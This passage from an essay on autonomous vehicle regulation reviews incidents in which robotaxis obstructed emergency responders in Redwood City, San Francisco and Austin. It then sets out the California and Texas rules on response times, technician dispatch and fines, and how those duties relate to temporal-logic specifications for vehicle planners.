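Cities have also found hazards that traffic codes only partly covered. American drivers already had to make way for ambulances and fire engines, but the codes were written for cars with a driver who could be waved on, shouted at or ordered out of the way. Conklin (2026) reports in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that before California's new law, robotaxi companies did not have to send help to the scene when their cars caused an obstruction.

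In August 2025, an automated car became stranded near a grass fire in Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. In December, a power cut in San Francisco stalled about 1,500 Waymos, and emergency crews who called the companies waited up to 53 minutes. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* cites both incidents as reasons for the bill.

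The best-known case happened on 1 March 2026 in Austin, Texas, after a mass shooting. An ambulance commander quoted in The Austin Chronicle said that a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route. Waymo told CBS News (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*) that the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way and that an officer assisted. The video shows the car inching forward without clearing the street until the officer gets in and drives it away. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the delay didn't significantly hinder the response.

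California has since introduced two sets of rules:

- California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules adopted in April. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Officials can declare a closed zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out of it.
- The law based on Cortese's bill takes effect in July 2028, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must send a technician when officials ask for one. A car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after that request can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

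These duties have clear time limits, so an engineer could write them in metric temporal logic. But most apply to the company rather than the car's trajectory. A planner that satisfies every formula about driving can still leave a car stranded in a power cut, and the new rules then set how soon a person must arrive.

The 30-minute limit also works like the thresholds in the predicates. It probably would not have applied in Austin, where an officer drove the car away. The limit may be realistic for sending a technician through city traffic, but an ambulance at a shooting can't wait even a few minutes.

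Texas is a less clear example of rules that follow harm, because its legislature passed the main law in 2025, before the Austin shooting. The authorization requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies must give the state a plan that explains how emergency crews can contact them, tell whether the car is driving itself, and remove it from the road.

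The law doesn't add a penalty for blocking an ambulance. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can act against a company's authorization only if a vehicle operates in a way that could result in serious bodily injury, according to its *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026). Police can still cite the company that holds the authorization for an ordinary traffic violation. The blocked ambulance in Austin reached the scene by another street, so the department would have had to show that the same behaviour was likely to seriously injure someone the next time.
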